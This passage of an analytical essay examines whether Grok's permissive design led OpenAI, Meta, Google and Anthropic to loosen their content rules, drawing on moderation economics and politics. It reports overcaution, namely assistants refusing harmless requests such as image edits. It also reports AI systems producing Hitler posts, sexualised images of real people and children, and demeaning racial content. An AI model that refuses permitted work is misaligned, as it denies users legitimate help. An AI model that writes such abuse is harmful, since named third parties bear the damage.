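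xAI launched Grok for paying subscribers, with few announced limits, which fits the theory. But an assistant differs from a social network in a way that matters here. In a private chat, nobody reads the abuse that other users request, so it puts no one off, and the company loses the main commercial reason that a network has for deleting posts. Public replies bring that reason back. By this logic a company should be stricter in public than in private, yet Common Sense Media found that the @grok account had looser limits than the app. xAI may have misjudged its own interests, or it may have valued the attention that public replies attract.

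Networks also have a commercial reason to protect the people under attack. Jiménez Durán collected 6,000 hateful tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting made Twitter 66% more likely to delete a tweet, though deletion was still rare. The people who posted the tweets behaved much as before. But users attacked in the reported tweets spent about 13% more time on Twitter over the next three weeks, or 13 minutes a week, according to his summary in ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022). The network could therefore show them more advertisements.

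The same effect could affect an assistant's owner if the target uses X. It would protect Will Stancil, who was reading the posts about himself, better than Małgorzata Tusk or a bereaved family with no account. Hostility can also attract some users while it repels others. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) concluded from another field experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, that networks face a trade-off between reducing toxic material and keeping people engaged.

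Both lines of research mostly measure benefits to users. Liu and colleagues find that a network deletes posts in more circumstances than a planner who cared only about users' welfare would, but that comparison leaves out harm to anyone else. Jiménez Durán finds that users told about stricter enforcement valued social media about the same as other users did, at about $34 a week. He infers that Twitter's policy may suit its users as well as its owners, provided that the harm outside the network is small. For a chatbot that writes abuse about named people, the main question is how large that harm is.

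A 2017 German law required large networks to remove illegal hate speech quickly. By 2022 Facebook had paid only €2 million in fines under it, according to ProMarket, but Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán report in *Moderating Without Censuring* that the law reduced hate online and offline without harming public debate. As with Ofcom and X, the threat of fines may have mattered more than the amount collected.

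### What rival companies changed

If permissive assistants were lowering content floors across the market, we would expect companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic to have made abuse of third parties easier after Grok's arrival. All four have relaxed some limits. The table shows which ones, whether the company named a competitor as the reason, and whether abuse of third parties became easier.

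| Company and change | What it loosened | Competitor named as the reason? | Abuse of third parties easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, filters for developers, September 2024 | Potentially any of the four kinds of limit | No | Possibly, in other companies' products |
| Meta, rules for users' posts, January 2025 | Disputed claims and hostility | Only for a separate change | Yes |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, February 2025 | Disputed claims | No | Not under the written rules |
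| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Refusals of harmless requests | No | No sign of it |
| OpenAI, image rules, March 2025 | Hate symbols in some contexts; pictures of real people | No | Somewhat |
| Meta, chatbot guidelines, reported August 2025 | Hostility | Unknown | Yes, on request |
| OpenAI, adult mode, announced October 2025 | Sexual fiction | No | No; OpenAI shelved it |

OpenAI announced its February 2025 rules in language close to that of the permissive assistants, writing that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" so long as the model does no significant harm. It credited outside feedback and its own research, and mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and the proposed rules. But the change concerned discussion, and the rules against hateful content and abuse stayed, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

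OpenAI's image rules of March 2025 went further, relaxing what users could ask of ChatGPT's new image generator, which could transform a user's own picture (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). ChatGPT had been refusing requests to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian, and she thought the refusals implied that those features were offensive.

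Jang's reasoning is persuasive for someone editing their own portrait. But the same edit can mock a stranger, who may not know it exists. Allowing such edits was the clearest case of OpenAI making abuse of third parties easier, though only to a limited extent. OpenAI let public figures opt out of having their likeness generated, and a reader asked under Jang's post what protection ordinary people would have. *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation* reported that the company also allowed hate symbols in educational or neutral settings, but not in praise of extremist causes.

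The Decoder suggested that xAI's looser image rules might have put pressure on OpenAI to keep up. The timing fits, since Grok had been producing images of politicians and celebrities since August 2024. Jang named no competitor, but that is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it had relaxed a safeguard to match Elon Musk's company.

OpenAI benefited from the launch. UTS (2025), an Australian university, reported the company's claim that a million people had signed up in an hour. But the tool was also much better than its predecessor and could write legible text in pictures, so it's unclear from the sign-ups how many people came for the looser rules.

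The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers dangers such as biological weapons, says the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk really has changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The invented example follows the same logic, but OpenAI's rules on abuse contain no such clause.

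Meta is the strongest example of a company lowering its content floor. On 7 January 2025 it dropped several restrictions on what Facebook and Instagram users could post about immigration and gender, and began to allow claims that gay and transgender people are mentally ill. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on Meta's services what they could say on television or in Congress. He cited X as proof that user-written notes could replace professional fact-checkers, not as a competitor. The new rules covered posts by people, so they did not directly change what Meta's chatbot could write.

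In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots. The guidelines generally prohibited hate speech but allowed statements demeaning people because of characteristics such as race, and they gave an argument for racial inferiority as an example of an acceptable answer. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed passages allowing romantic conversations with children but said it had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised.

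The exception made it easier for users to get hostile output on request than OpenAI's hard rule on protected groups would. It may also help explain Llama 4's low score in the Anti-Defamation League's index. But Reuters did not establish when Meta wrote the exception, so it isn't clear that the company lowered an earlier floor. It is also unclear whether Grok influenced the exception. Reuters reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the company's chatbots boring. That suggests pressure to hold users' attention, which any popular product can create.

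Google's change was less visible to the public. When it released updated Gemini models for developers in September 2024, it turned off their adjustable safety filters by default and let each developer choose the settings. It kept some protections on for everyone, including those against child abuse material. The models themselves could still refuse requests, but businesses that kept the default settings no longer had the adjustable filters as an additional safeguard.

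Anthropic published a narrower change, saying in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the model before it. This seems to have done little harm to third parties, since a later Claude model led the Anti-Defamation League's index.

Most of these changes therefore concerned disputed claims or harmless requests. Showing that a race had begun would require an example of a large, previously strict company that started letting its assistant write abuse about real people soon after losing customers to a more permissive rival. Meta comes closest, but there is no public evidence that it had lost customers to Grok.

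### Other reasons to loosen the rules

Companies were hearing complaints about refusals before Grok existed. A model that declines to write a villain's dialogue frustrates customers who mean no harm. Jang argues that developers fixate on hypothetical dangers and undervalue small everyday benefits such as jokes. These objections to refusals explain the Claude and Model Spec changes well, since both removed refusals that protected nobody in particular, but they explain Meta's exception for demeaning statements much less well.

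Competition still plays a part in this explanation, because annoyed customers can leave. But they could switch to any assistant that answers reasonable requests, including one that doesn't advertise insults. A company can respond to that pressure by cutting unnecessary refusals without lowering its content floor for third parties.

Politics also pushed companies towards looser rules. Zuckerberg announced Meta's changes two weeks before President Trump took office and called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point". OpenAI published its new rules three weeks after the inauguration. Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*, a copy of a press article, suggested that the company might be trying to please the new administration and described a wider change of attitude in Silicon Valley. Neither company admitted acting to please the government, but Meta's announcement makes the link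 to the election hard to dismiss.

Trump made government pressure formal on 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok's Hitler posts, by signing an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of its examples of bias was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. This was evidently Google's Gemini, which in 2024 had drawn popes and America's founders as women or as people of other races.

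The order came too late to explain the changes of early 2025. It could still influence later ones, because it tells agencies to include a contract term that makes the supplier pay the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules. In the invented example, this term would penalize the supplier for being too strict if officials classed a particular limit as ideology. But an assistant can answer neutrally about immigration without insulting immigrants, and the order does not ask companies to permit abuse. The order also calls its first principle "truth-seeking", a phrase that xAI had been using to sell Grok for two years.

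Companies responded partly by competing over neutrality. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of how evenly models treated opposing political requests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Grok 4 scored 96%. Anthropic ran the test itself, but it had little reason to favor Grok. Even-handedness scores don't measure abuse of third parties, and Grok 4 came last in the Anti-Defamation League's index.

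A third explanation, which OpenAI has given publicly, is that filters improved. Jang attributed the new image rules partly to "more precise technical levers", which let the company block particular misuses instead of refusing whole subjects. OpenAI later described how such a system works in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. One set of classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, checks the written request. Another checks any picture the user uploads, and a final step examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI reports in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, that it kept the same foundations and added safeguards.

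Liu and colleagues predicted that even a network with no competitors would loosen its rules if its technology for finding extreme posts was already accurate enough and kept improving. The network could then keep mild users happy while deleting less, so a looser standard would be more profitable, and the average post would become more extreme. Relaxed rules following better filters are therefore poor evidence that competition is lowering standards. They don't prove that the change is safe either, because the company gets the profit from a looser standard while some of the resulting harm falls on others.

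Cost-cutting may also have played a part. Harris (2024), who had worked on protecting elections and public figures at Meta, told a Senate committee that safety teams had shrunk dramatically across the industry over the previous two years. That decline began before Grok's launch in November 2023, so xAI cannot have started it. Having fewer staff can weaken enforcement of a content floor even when the written rules stay the same.

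### Restraint as a selling point

OpenAI, with its adult mode, is the best example of a company that announced a looser product and then backed away. In August 2025, weeks after xAI launched its flirtatious companions, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. He replied that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults.

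This sequence looks like the invented example, with a strict company boasting of its restraint and then following its rival, though OpenAI was proposing fiction, not sexualised photographs of strangers. Altman presented the change as treating adults like adults.

OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode twice. A spokesman said of one delay that the company had more important work but still believed in the principle, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described a five-month effort that ended after staff, investors and advisors objected. OpenAI confirmed the pause, but the account of the dispute came from anonymous sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans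 for ChatGPT adult mode*.

OpenAI gave two reasons for retreating from its plans for an NSFW chatbot. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reported that the company was concentrating on other products and had closed its video generator Sora that week for the same reason. OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It may therefore have been short of staff and computing power as well as worried about risk.

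Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* cited Grok's sexualised images of real people and children as a recent example of what could go wrong. The writer drew that comparison, and OpenAI is not known to have given Grok as a reason for stopping work on the mode. Still, the invented example should include investors and employees among those a company can lose, because OpenAI had expected customers for the adult mode and the objections came from those two groups.

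Other companies advertised restraint more consistently. In October 2025, about a week after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said Microsoft would not provide erotic chatbots. Amazon chose a middle course with its Sassy mode for Alexa+, which is rude but is not supposed to target other people. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a published safety report, though they did so in personal posts rather than advertisements.

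These examples support the idea of a split market better than that of a race to lower content floors. A permissive company can attract people who want a sharper tone or fewer refusals, while larger rivals keep the schools, families and businesses that a looser product would drive away. Social networks have divided in this way before. ProMarket reports that new registrations at Gab soared around the time that large networks suspended Trump in 2021, and that users moved to Mastodon, which they considered safer, when Musk bought Twitter. Gab's small revenue suggests that such a niche may be worth little to a company without an audience like X's.

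Grok has also become stricter. After the Hitler posts, xAI promised to block hate speech, and it later limited the editing of photographs. A company that profited every time it lowered its content floor would not have made these changes, even under pressure. But xAI kept the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes.

A market split between stricter and less filtered assistants leaves third parties exposed even if no other company loosens its filters. ChatGPT's refusals don't protect a woman whose photograph is on X if the person harassing her uses Grok.
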